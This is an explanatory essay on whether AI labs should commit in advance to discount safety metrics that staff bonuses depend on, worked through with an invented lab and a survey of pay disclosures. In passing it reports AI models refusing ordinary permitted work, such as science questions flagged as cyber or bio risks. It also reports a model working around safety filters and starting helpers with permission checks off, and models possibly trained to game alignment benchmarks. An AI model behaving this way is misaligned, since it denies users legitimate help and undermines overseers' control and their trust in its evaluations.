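# Should an AI lab commit in advance to discount safety metrics that staff are paid on?

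## What would it mean to discount a safety metric that staff are paid on?

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, test their models for safety before release and monitor them afterwards. A safety metric is any number a lab uses to judge the safety of a model or of its own conduct. Economists would call it a performance measure. Some labs also link bonuses, reviews or promotions to these metrics, which gives staff a reason to work on safety but also a reason to raise the number whether or not safety improves. One possible response is a pre-committed discount, a rule the lab makes before seeing any results that it will rely less on a metric once staff rewards depend on it.

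### What labs measure

The simplest safety metrics are refusal rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with tighter and looser safeguards, reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts to which the model replied without facilitating the harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model scored 94.67% when testers reached it directly, with no standing instructions, and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic's instructions accompany the conversation. Both figures are correct, although they differ by almost five points. Refusal rates also inform release decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains why the company judged its Astra model fit for release, includes a refusal rate of 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreak tests (attempts to get a model past its restrictions),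 compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm a model is capable of doing, so a higher score indicates greater danger. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. If a lab paid its testers for low scores on tests like this, they would have an incentive to test less thoroughly.

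Other metrics describe what happens once a model is in use. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, or starting helper programs with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Labs also have to track serious incidents. In California, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency agency, within 15 days of discovery, according to National Law Review. An incident count depends on somebody noticing the incident and recording it. Another metric is the time a lab takes to fix flaws that people report. For OpenAI's round-the-clock programme to investigate and address new jailbreaks, the natural measure would be the hours between report and repair.

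### An invented lab

Larkfield is an invented lab. Its red team, which attacks the lab's own model to find weak points, keeps a list of 1,000 harmful requests. Its training team tries to produce a model that refuses them. The two teams share one metric, the percentage of these requests that the model refuses.

Larkfield wants to know how often the model will refuse harmful requests from actual users, who will phrase them in ways that nobody on the red team thought of. Last year's model refused 92% of the list, and a check of real traffic gave about the same figure. This year the release committee will approve a new model only if it expects the model to refuse at least 96% of harmful requests in real use. Also starting this year, every member of both teams earns $1,000 for each percentage point above 92. In December the new model refuses 98% of the list.

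The six extra points could have come from honest effort. Perhaps the training team noticed that the old model complied with harmful requests whenever a user put them inside a short story, and trained the new model on thousands of fresh examples until it refused them. The new model will then also refuse more often in real use, so safety has improved along with the metric.

They could also have come from misdirected effort, which is real work on what the metric covers at the expense of what it leaves out. Larkfield's list contains only single messages, so a training team that watches it will spend little time on long conversations in which a user steers the model towards harm step by step, a danger that Anthropic tests separately. Or the team might make the model refuse more of everything. That prevents some harm, but the metric doesn't count the harmless requests the model also refuses. Anthropic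 reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The loss can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, says the evaluators who run a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, having flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Those refusals came from a deliberate protective policy and nobody has tied them to bonuses, but they show how much room a model has to improve its safety score by refusing. Labs know this, and tend to report needless refusals too. Anthropic gives a rate for Fable 5.1 (0% without instructions, 0.34% on claude.ai), and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of error.

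Gaming a metric means improving it without improving the safety it is meant to measure. Larkfield's training team could train the model on the 1,000 requests themselves. The red team could quietly retire the hardest ones. The red team is in an awkward position because its job is to make the model fail, and it now loses money whenever the model does. Either team could also press for looser grading. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then supplied related detail anyway. In one scenario, it declined to name an injection dose but then explained specific ways to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many such replies even though they discouraged drug use. A grader who looked only for a refusal in the first sentence would have passed them all, and the rate would have gone up with no change in the model.

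The committee sees the same 98% reading in each of these cases, so it can't tell them apart. The staff may not know which case they are in either. For example, companies publish alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks. This could happen without anyone at the lab planning it.

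### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general worry is older than AI. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experience after the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The paper's best-known line, now called Goodhart's law, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when somebody collected the data. At Larkfield, last year's agreement between the list and real traffic was real, but nobody then earned a bonus by raising one without the other.

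Most people know the law by a later, blunter wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The difference matters because a discount makes sense only for a metric that has lost some of its value and kept the rest. If a metric became worthless the moment anyone's pay depended on it, the right weight would be zero. Metrics can also lose value in different ways, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several in which pushing hard on a metric stops helping or starts to do harm.

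The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell (1979) wrote in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the score became the goal.

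Campbell's law covers two kinds of damage, which a lab should distinguish. The refusal rate may become misleading, and the red team may also stop looking for hard attacks. Reading the rate more cautiously protects a committee from being misled, but it doesn't by itself get the red team to write hard attacks.

Goodhart wrote about measures used for control and Campbell about measures used for decisions, so neither law is specifically about pay. Larkfield's metric was under some pressure before any bonus existed, because the training team wanted its model released.

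### Two weights

"Discount the metric" can therefore mean two different things. The pay weight is how strongly a person's bonus, rating or promotion depends on the metric. At Larkfield it is $1,000 per point. The decision weight is how strongly the lab's safety decisions depend on it. Suppose the committee starts from last year's 92% and adds some fraction of any improvement:

expected refusal rate in real use = 92 + decision weight × (reading − 92)

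With a decision weight of 1, the committee counts every extra point in full, and with a weight of 0.6 it counts six-tenths of the gain. The two discounts apply to a reading of 98% as follows.

| What Larkfield lowers | Without a discount | With a discount | Result at a reading of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay weight | $1,000 per point | $400 per point | Each bonus falls from $6,000 to $2,400 |
| Decision weight | 1 | 0.6 | The estimate falls from 98% to 95.6%, below the 96% bar, and the model stays in the lab |

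Lowering the pay weight changes what staff stand to gain, whereas lowering the decision weight changes what the committee believes and affects staff incentives only to the extent that staff care what the committee decides. If the training team cares only about the bonus, it will game the list as much as before when the decision weight is lowered, and the committee will only be more guarded about the result.

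If the team badly wants its model released, the decision weight also affects its incentives, though a fixed bar makes the effect hard to predict. The team needs a reading of 96% to clear the bar with a weight of 1, and about 98.7% with a weight of 0.6. Some teams would give up on gaming the metric enough to reach the higher reading, and others would game it more.

### A promise and a second look

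Labs routinely doubt results after seeing them, and they don't need to commit in advance to do so. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that test material might have entered the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Anthropic ran a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards through a simulated influence campaign, and the model scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated (so easy that it no longer separates strong models). Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment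 tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

In each case the lab looked at a result and then decided how far to believe it. A well-informed lab that does this every time will settle on what economists call the ex-post optimal weight, which is the weight that gives the most accurate estimate given what staff have already done. Staff can foresee this kind of doubt, but they also foresee that the lab will believe the number exactly as far as the evidence allows.

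A lab that commits to a discount in advance fixes the metric's weight before the work begins, sets it lower than the evidence will later seem to justify, and keeps to it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives an example in which a decision-maker promises to give the data a weight of 0.6 and finds, once the data are in, that they deserve 0.75. The data deserve more weight than promised because the lower weight gives people less reason to manipulate them. Under the paper's assumptions, the benefit of cleaner data outweighs the loss from giving them too little weight.

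The rule is still uncomfortable to follow. With a reading of 98%, a weight of 0.75 would put Larkfield's estimate at 96.5%, above the bar, but the promised weight of 0.6 puts it at 95.6%, below the bar. The committee would have to hold back a model that, on its own best estimate, is safe enough to release, and do so in front of the training team.

### What Larkfield stands to lose

Suppose the committee makes no promise, takes the 98% at face value and approves the model. Suppose also that four of the six new points came from training on the list. The true refusal rate is then 94%. If users send the model a million harmful requests a month, it will answer 60,000 of them instead of the 20,000 the committee expected.

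Suppose the six-point gain was entirely real. A decision weight of 0.6 would reduce a true 98% to 95.6%, and Larkfield would delay a model that is safer than the one its customers already use. It would have paid two teams for a year to produce information and then thrown part of it away. The decision weight would not reduce staff pay, whereas a lower pay weight costs each person $3,600. But staff who did exactly what the lab asked would notice that their work counted for six-tenths of what they achieved, and some of them took the job because they wanted that work to count. Larkfield cannot exempt the honest teams because it can't tell which ones they are, which is why it needs the discount.

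## Do AI developers tie safety metrics to pay or promotion?

There is no clear public record of an AI developer paying staff by formula on a model-safety metric, as Larkfield does. The nearest documented case is Microsoft, which in 2024 began linking executive bonuses and ordinary employees' reviews to computer security. That covers the protection of networks, accounts and customer data from attackers, not the safety of a model's behaviour.

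Most of what outsiders know about pay comes from two kinds of document. A company listed on a US stock exchange sends shareholders a yearly proxy statement explaining how it pays a few top executives, and a company going public files a prospectus with similar information. Neither document has to explain how the company rewards the engineers who train a model or the testers who look for ways to make it misbehave.

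### Microsoft

In 2024 a US government review board criticised Microsoft's security culture, after hackers linked to China broke into customers' email in 2023. From July 2024, cybersecurity made up a third of each senior leader's individual performance assessment. In August the company made security a mandatory priority in every employee's performance review, though any effect on pay depended on a manager's judgement.

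Press reports in late 2025 disagreed about whether Microsoft had since dropped the priority from employee reviews, and what the company has published since doesn't settle the question. *Securing our future* (2026), a Microsoft progress report from July, calls security "a core responsibility for every employee" and reports that over 99% of full-time staff completed mandatory training. Both statements could be true whether or not Microsoft still grades employees on security.

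Microsoft's executive bonuses are better documented. According to its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a formula based on revenue and operating income determined 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus and 50% of the other top executives' bonuses. The rest depended on an evaluation of each person's contributions in three weighted categories. One of these, Security, was new, and Microsoft merged two older categories to make room for it.

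How much money did that put at stake? The answer below assumes that Security carried the one-third share announced in 2024.

| | Chief executive | Other top executives |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the cash bonus that depends on judgement | 30% | 50% |
| Security's share of the cash bonus | 10% | about 17% |
| Part of target pay that comes as shares | 83% | about 82% on average |
| Security's share of total target pay | 1.2% to 1.7% | about 3% at most, on average |

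According to Microsoft, shares made up 83% of Nadella's target pay, and shares and cash bonus together made up over 95%. The cash bonus was therefore between 12% and 17% of the total, and a tenth of that gives the range of 1.2% to 1.7%.

This is a small part of Nadella's pay. With 83% of his target pay in shares, a 2% fall in Microsoft's share price would cost him about as much as scoring zero on security. Executives probably also care how the board rates them, in which case this comparison understates the category's importance. Still, with such a small share of pay at stake, security-linked pay seems unlikely to overwhelm or transform an executive's other motives.

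Microsoft also used a formula for the financial goals and judgement for security, even though it had plenty of security metrics. In the July 2026 report, Microsoft lists about a dozen numerical results, including that strong multifactor authentication (a login check that resists stolen passwords) protects 99.97% of its pairs of users and devices, and that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused apps. Some of these figures would be safer to tie to pay than others. Staff can raise a training completion rate by clicking through the course, but removing an app is harder to fake. There is no public evidence that any of these figures determines anyone's bonus.

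In a judged category, the people assessing an executive can mark down a security number that looks too good, much as the Larkfield committee could take a second look at its 98%. Executives know this, but they have no promise about how large the markdown will be. As far as Microsoft has disclosed, then, its scheme has no pre-committed discount of the kind Larkfield is considering.

Account security is also easier to measure than model safety, because Microsoft can in principle check whether every account has multifactor authentication switched on. Larkfield can't test every way a user might phrase a harmful request, so its metric has to use a sample, and staff can train the model on that sample. In its 2025 proxy, Microsoft praises its leaders for their attention to responsible AI, including testing and monitoring "to prevent harmful outcomes like bias or misuse", but the category it added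 to the bonus was Security.

Financial metrics still mattered the following year. Microsoft filed its next proxy statement on 21 October 2026, according to *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) put Nadella's pay for the year at $90.6 million and attributed the dip to weaker Xbox revenue.

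### Anthropic

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. They also received stock options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. The units start to pay out after Anthropic lists on the stock market, in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as the holder still works there.

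The only two conditions that anyone has reported are staying at the company and the company's stock market listing. In KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, Reuters reporters who saw the prospectus describe the same two. Neither depends on a refusal rate, an incident count or any other safety metric.

The founders' equal pay is further evidence. Gerut quotes the company's rule that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation", and the seven co-founders do different jobs, from running the company to overseeing its computing power. If they all receive the same amount, none of them earns more because their own part of the company scored well on a safety test. They could still all receive an equal bonus tied to a company-wide safety metric, but nobody has reported one.

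The pay tables cover only Anthropic's executive officers, who include just two of its seven founders, the Amodeis. So the tables don't show how the company rewards its red team or whether it considers safety results when promoting researchers.

Anthropic's public commitments on incentives concern the people at the top of its governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested" and have the power to elect a majority of the board. The special shares through which they vote carry no right to profits. This keeps a financial motive away from the people who choose most of the directors, but it doesn't cover the people who write, run or grade safety tests, who have the best opportunity to change the results.

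### OpenAI, xAI, Google and Amazon

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, SpaceX now owns xAI, and both SpaceX and OpenAI were taking steps to go public around the time Anthropic first filed. A general news search found no statement from OpenAI or xAI that links staff pay to a model-safety metric. This is only weak evidence that neither has such a scheme, because a private company can run one for years without telling anyone.

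Before it listed in June 2026, SpaceX gave Musk the most explicit pay-for-results scheme at any owner of an AI lab. Gerut reports that he received 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both require SpaceX to reach certain market values, and one also requires a human colony on Mars, while the other requires data centres in space. If Musk meets every goal, the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion.

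Boards are evidently willing to tie very large sums to unusual goals that aren't directly about profit. A colony on Mars would be harder to fake than a refusal rate, which is an advantage in a condition for pay. But the awards apply only to Musk and don't show how xAI pays its researchers.

The clearest published pay figures for Alphabet, which owns Google, and for Amazon concern the value of shares. According to Reuters totals for 2025 carried by KSL, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made $10.9 million, of which $8.8 million paid for personal security. On a different measure, which counts changes in the value of shares he had yet to receive, his total was $213.9 million. The equivalent figures for Andy Jassy at Amazon were $2.1 million and $13.2 million. For an executive with a large shareholding, then, the year's salary and bonus can be small compared with the effect of a change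 in the share price. These totals can't establish whether either company attaches a safety condition to any of its awards, and the same question is open for Meta.

### What companies reward when they put AI into pay

Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found 58 companies, about 2%, that had included AI in executive incentives in some form (Haggerty, *AI in Incentive Plans*). Only about seven of the 58 (12%) used an explicit AI metric. Another 60% included AI in broader goals such as modernising the company's technology, and the remaining 28% considered it when assessing an executive's individual performance.

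Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, and most reward adoption. One industrial company replaced the environmental and social component of its annual bonus with a measure of how widely its staff used AI, weighted at roughly 5%. A large retailer included AI in long-term share awards linked to its digital tools. A few companies rewarded caution. A financial services firm included milestones for AI governance alongside those for deployment, and another organisation gave an executive the personal goal of setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks.

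Haggerty sees measurement as the main obstacle. A company that pays for deployment may get tools that nobody uses, and one that can't measure results credibly may do better with a qualitative assessment, which is what Microsoft chose for security. Boards may also lack safety formulas for less thoughtful reasons, such as never having considered them, and the review can't show which explanation is right.

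The review is evidence that AI metrics of any kind are rare in executive pay, but it doesn't show that no AI developer uses a safety metric to reward its technical staff. It covers senior people at listed companies, and a company that rewarded safe AI development under a general heading such as "strategy" might not be among the 58.

### European guidance and outside scrutiny

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers incentives at AI developers. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture include setting incentives, and giving enough independence to staff who assess and reduce systemic risks, to "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment of the systemic risks". Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable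 models could cause.

The two aims in that phrase can conflict. Larkfield's bonus arguably serves the first, since it gives the training team a reason to make the model refuse more harmful requests. But it damages the second, because the red team earns more if it finds less. A lab could satisfy both by paying the training team on the metric and the red team on something else. The code prescribes no bonus, metric or pay weight, and it lists incentives only as one example among several, so a company could follow the measure without changing anyone's pay.

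Another possible source of information is the AI Safety Index, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices. For the Winter 2025 edition, the institute sent companies a survey that included questions about whistleblowing (Future of Life Institute, 2025). When asked why any such policy it had was private, Anthropic pointed to a page on its website and wrote that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future". Whistleblowing rules protect a junior tester who reports a colleague for dropping the hardest prompts from a safety test, but they don't remove whatever reward led the colleague to distort the metric.

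### Shares and promotion

A lab that pays no safety bonuses can still give its staff a financial interest in its safety metrics. The lab uses those metrics to decide whether to release a model. A successful release can make the company more valuable, and many staff own part of it.

Investors do consider what the models can do. PitchBook (2026), which supplies data on private companies, gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its advantage over competitors. Its analysts cited Claude Opus 4.8's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a software engineering test, 69.2% to 58.6%. A lab that holds back its strongest model may lose such a lead, at least for a while, which would hurt both the lab and its staff.

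Gerut reports that each Anthropic co-founder holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, gives an estimated listing price of $70 to $78 a share. The difference between the top and bottom of that range is worth about $1.9 billion to each founder. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave each of them about $380 million of the difference. The pledges aren't legally binding, and a founder who intends to give the money away may still want to have more to give.

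Suppose an ordinary member of Larkfield's training team owns $1 million of its shares (20,000 at $50 each) and expects the new model's release to raise the share price by 3%. That person would expect to gain $30,000 from the release, five times the $6,000 bonus for a reading of 98%.

The effect is strongest at the release threshold. Suppose the committee takes readings at face value and requires a 96% refusal rate. If the model refuses 959 of the 1,000 requests, the employee gets a $3,900 bonus and the lab doesn't release the model. If it refuses 960, the bonus is $4,000, the lab releases the model and the employee's shares gain $30,000. The extra refusal is worth $30,100 to the employee, only $100 of which comes from the bonus.

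So if Larkfield abolished its safety bonus, nearly all of the pressure at the bar would remain. Lowering the decision weight to 0.6 would only move that pressure from the 960th refusal to the 987th, which would still be worth about $30,000 to someone with these shares.

The example may exaggerate the incentive. If a low reading only delays the release by a month while the team fixes the model, the employee loses much less than $30,000. Most employees also have little influence over whether a release happens, even if their shares give them a reason to want one. The worry applies mainly to the few people who can affect the metric, including those who choose the prompts or grade the answers.

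Shares can also reward caution. A serious incident might bring lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, and staff who have to wait years for their shares would lose money too. Suppose that releasing the model too early carries a 2% chance of an incident that halves the price. The expected loss on $1 million of shares is $10,000, which offsets a third of the gain from release. At a 6% chance, the expected loss would offset the whole gain. However, the share price reflects only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for. If most of the damage falls on other people, an employee who thinks only about the shares will be too willing to release.

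Promotion can create a similar bias even when staff hold no shares. A training team that ships a model can cite the release when its members come up for promotion. A tester who finds a flaw that delays the model by two months has helped prevent a harm that nobody will observe, and may have annoyed the people whose support they need for promotion. Managers who understand this can correct for it, and labs with a strong safety mission may well do so. But AI developers have said very little publicly about how they weigh the two kinds of work.

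These implicit rewards complicate the rule that Larkfield is considering, under which a pre-committed discount applies once staff rewards depend on a metric. The rule would cover no documented model-safety metric if only formula bonuses count as rewards, but almost every metric that a lab uses in release decisions if shares count too. A lab would have to choose one of these definitions, or a threshold between them, for its commitment to have a clear meaning.

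### What outsiders can't see

The evidence that labs don't use a formula to tie pay to model safety is strongest for Anthropic's founders, whose equal pay and reported conditions make such a formula unlikely. It is weakest for researchers and testers at every lab, who matter most, because no company has to publish their bonus terms or promotion criteria. Some team may already have a refusal rate among its annual goals, which would be ordinary for a technology company and wouldn't necessarily appear in a prospectus or a system card.

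A lab could easily end the uncertainty by stating, next to each safety metric it publishes, whether anyone's bonus, rating or promotion depended on the result. Without that statement, someone who reads that a model refused 99% of harmful requests can't tell whether the people who produced the figure earned more because it was high.

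## How does paying on an imperfect metric change what staff do?

A bonus on a safety metric gives staff a reason to work harder at whatever raises it. Whether the AI model ends up safer depends partly on what they would otherwise have done with their time, which early economic models of incentive pay left out. In the standard model of the 1970s, an employee had only one task and chose how hard to work at it, so a bonus couldn't draw effort away from other work. The employer could observe only the result, which also depended on luck. Tying pay to that result increased effort but made the employee's income less certain.

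In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms "can be very dysfunctional" and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. His example was Wells Fargo, an American bank where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

### Several tasks and one metric

The theory behind that conclusion began as an attempt to explain why many employees earn a fixed wage even where the employer has good measures of output and a bonus would change how they work. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explained this by modelling employees who have more than one task. Its main illustration was a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such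 as curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed wage would do less harm.

The model relies on two assumptions about effort. First, people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and within that amount they don't mind which tasks they do, so they are happy to follow their employer's wishes. Second, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other, so spending more time on one makes further time on the rest more tiring.

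An engineer at Larkfield, for example, willingly works eight hours a day, split between two tasks. Task 1 is fixing known failures, the requests on the list that the model still answers. Task 2 is looking for unknown failures, which the list doesn't cover. The safety value of a day's work is the square root of (hours on task 1 × hours on task 2). Each task is therefore worthless without the other. Finding failures helps no one if nobody fixes them, and fixing only the failures on the list leaves users exposed to all the others.

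On a fixed salary, the engineer follows the lab's wishes and splits the day evenly, which produces a value of √(4 × 4) = 4. Larkfield then adds a bonus that depends only on task 1. An hour on task 2 earns nothing extra, so the engineer spends all eight hours on task 1 and the value falls to √(8 × 0) = 0. Even a tiny bonus has this effect. A large one might persuade the engineer to work twelve hours, but the value would still be √(12 × 0) = 0.

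Holmström and Milgrom proved a general version of this result, using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This may be why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common. Commercial building contracts often do, and commercial clients are better able to specify and check quality.

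The engineer in Larkfield's example spends no time on unknown failures, but an engineer who cares about them even a little will keep some time for them. Suppose the bonus lengthens the workday to ten hours.

| Hours on task 1 | Hours on task 2 | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no bonus) | 4 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |

If the engineer splits the longer day into seven hours and three, the bonus has improved safety, but if the split is eight and two, Larkfield has paid for two extra hours and gained nothing. We can't tell from theory which of these rows describes a real team, because that depends on how strongly its members respond to money and how much they care about the neglected task.

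### The best pay weight on a distorted metric

Larkfield may therefore want to pay some bonus, and if so it needs to know how large the bonus should be. The usual model for this comes from the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) and resembles work by the economist George Baker (1992). *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) gives a compact version in which an employee's true contribution is too nuanced to specify in a contract, so pay has to depend on something an outsider could verify.

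Let *a* be the extra effort that Larkfield's staff put into fixing known failures, beyond what they would do for salary alone, and let *b* be their extra effort on looking for unknown ones. The numbers are invented, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars:

- safety value = 3a + 4b
- metric = 5a
- cost of the effort to staff = ½(a² + b²)

The squares mean each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. Larkfield has to compensate its staff for their effort in some way, so the sensible goal is the largest net gain, the safety value minus the cost.

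If Larkfield could observe and reward both kinds of effort, it would want more of each until the next unit cost as much as it was worth, which happens at a = 3 and b = 4. The safety value is then 9 + 16 = 25, the cost is ½(9 + 16) = 12.5, and the net gain is 12.5.

Larkfield can pay staff only on the metric. If the pay weight is *s*, staff earn 5s for each unit of *a* and nothing for *b*, so they choose a = 5s and b = 0. The safety value is then 15s and the cost is 12.5s². The net gain, 15s − 12.5s², is highest when s = 0.6.

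| Pay weight | Effort on known failures | Metric | Safety value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The best Larkfield can do is 4.5, or 36% of the 12.5 it would gain if it could reward everything. With a pay weight of 1 the metric reaches 25, exactly the safety value in the ideal case, but the actual safety value is 15. Above 1.2 the lab would be better off with no bonus. The penalty for moderate caution is small by comparison: cutting the weight from 0.6 to 0.4 costs only half a unit of net gain. (What a larger cut would cost in lost effort and morale is a separate matter.)

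The 36% also has a geometric meaning. On a graph, the safety value is an arrow that runs three units along the *a* axis and four units up the *b* axis, and the metric is an arrow that runs five units along the *a* axis. The angle between them is about 53 degrees, and its cosine is 0.6. Baker proposed this cosine as a measure of how well a metric matches the employer's goal. In Gibbons and Kaplan's version, the best pay weight is the length of the value arrow divided by the length of the metric arrow, times the cosine. Both arrows are five units long, so the best weight is 0.6. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the share of the ideal gain an employer can achieve is the square of the cosine, which here is 0.6² = 0.36.

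The angle precisely measures distortion, the mismatch between the actions that raise the metric and those that raise safety. The size of the best pay weight is a poor guide to distortion. If Larkfield multiplied every reading by ten, the best weight would fall to 0.06, but the lab would still get 36% of the ideal gain. A better metric would increase that share. For example, a metric of 4a + 3b still emphasises the wrong task, but it has a cosine of 0.96 and would give the lab 92% of the ideal gain.

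Suppose staff can also spend effort *g* on gaming the metric, such as by training the model on the exact wording of the list, and each unit raises the metric by 5 without improving safety. If gaming is as costly to staff as the other tasks, half of the effort that the bonus buys will go into gaming. The best pay weight falls to 0.3 and the net gain to 2.25, which is 18% of the ideal. If Larkfield didn't know about the gaming and kept the weight at 0.6, staff would choose *a* = 3 and *g* = 3. The metric would be 30, but the safety value and the cost would both be 9, so the lab would gain nothing.

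### Noise is a different problem

A metric can also be imperfect because it is noisy, moving for reasons nobody controls. If Larkfield drew 1,000 fresh requests every year and the true refusal rate was 96%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate up or down by about 0.6 points. At $1,000 a point, that would raise or lower each person's bonus by about $600.

People who dislike uncertain pay want compensation for it, so noise also lowers the best pay weight. In the formula that Budde takes from Feltham and Xie, the weight in Larkfield's example becomes

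best pay weight = 15 / (25 + risk term)

where the risk term is the staff's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the metric. With no noise this is 15/25, or 0.6 again. With a risk term of 25, the best weight is 0.3 and the net gain is 2.25.

Those are the same two numbers as in the gaming example. Holmström and Milgrom noted that an employer facing wasteful manipulation can end up choosing the same incentives as one facing noise. A lab that knows only that its bonus should be small therefore can't tell whether its metric suffers from noise or gaming, and the remedies differ. Testing four times as many requests cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises the best weight to 0.48 and the net gain to 3.6. But testing more requests doesn't reduce gaming if staff can train the model on 4,000 requests as easily as on 1,000. Larkfield still lost 64% of the ideal gain with the original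 metric, 5a, which contained no noise.

The difference matters to the release committee too. Noise is as likely to make a reading too high as too low, so the committee can reduce the error by repeating the test and averaging the results. Averaging doesn't help when a team has trained its model on the list, because every reading will make the model look safer than it is.

Reducing noise can even make distortion worse. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) gives the example of a company that judges its chief executive on accounting figures instead of the share price. The figures depend less on outside events, but they encourage the executive to focus on the short term. Larkfield faces a similar choice between its refusal list and a count of serious incidents in real use. The list gives steadier readings, largely because it leaves out many kinds of failure. The incident count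 can include any kind of failure, even those nobody thought to test for, but serious incidents are so rare that a careful team could have more of them in a year than a careless one.

Noise can also cause staff to neglect a task that the lab does measure. Suppose Larkfield had a separate metric for each kind of effort, an exact one for *a* and a very noisy one for *b*. It could pay the full 3 for each unit of *a*. But with a risk term of 3 on the metric for *b*, the best payment for *b* would be only 1 per unit, although *b* is worth 4. Staff would then choose b = 1 instead of b = 4. Chaigneau (2024), summarizing Feltham and Xie's paper in *Executive Compensation*, describes this as departing from the ideal mix of actions to reduce the employee's risk.

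At Larkfield, distortion is probably the more serious problem. A $600 swing in a bonus won't trouble an engineer who holds $1 million of the lab's shares, but that engineer can still have strong reasons to favour work that raises the metric.

### Which safety tasks compete?

Larkfield's staff do more than two things, and some of their work is much easier to count than the rest.

| Task | What Larkfield can count | What the count leaves out |
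|---|---|---|
| Fixing failures on the list | Share of requests refused | Whether the fix works on new wording |
| Repairing flaws that users report | Hours from report to repair | Flaws that nobody reported |
| Looking for unknown failures | Attacks tried, new failures found | How many failures remain |
| Raising doubts about a result | Objections filed | Doubts that people kept to themselves |

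The search for unknown failures is hard to reward because a month without new findings could mean either that the model has few failures left or that the testers didn't look very hard. A count of new failures doesn't distinguish between the two, and a team paid per failure could raise its count by reporting trivial ones.

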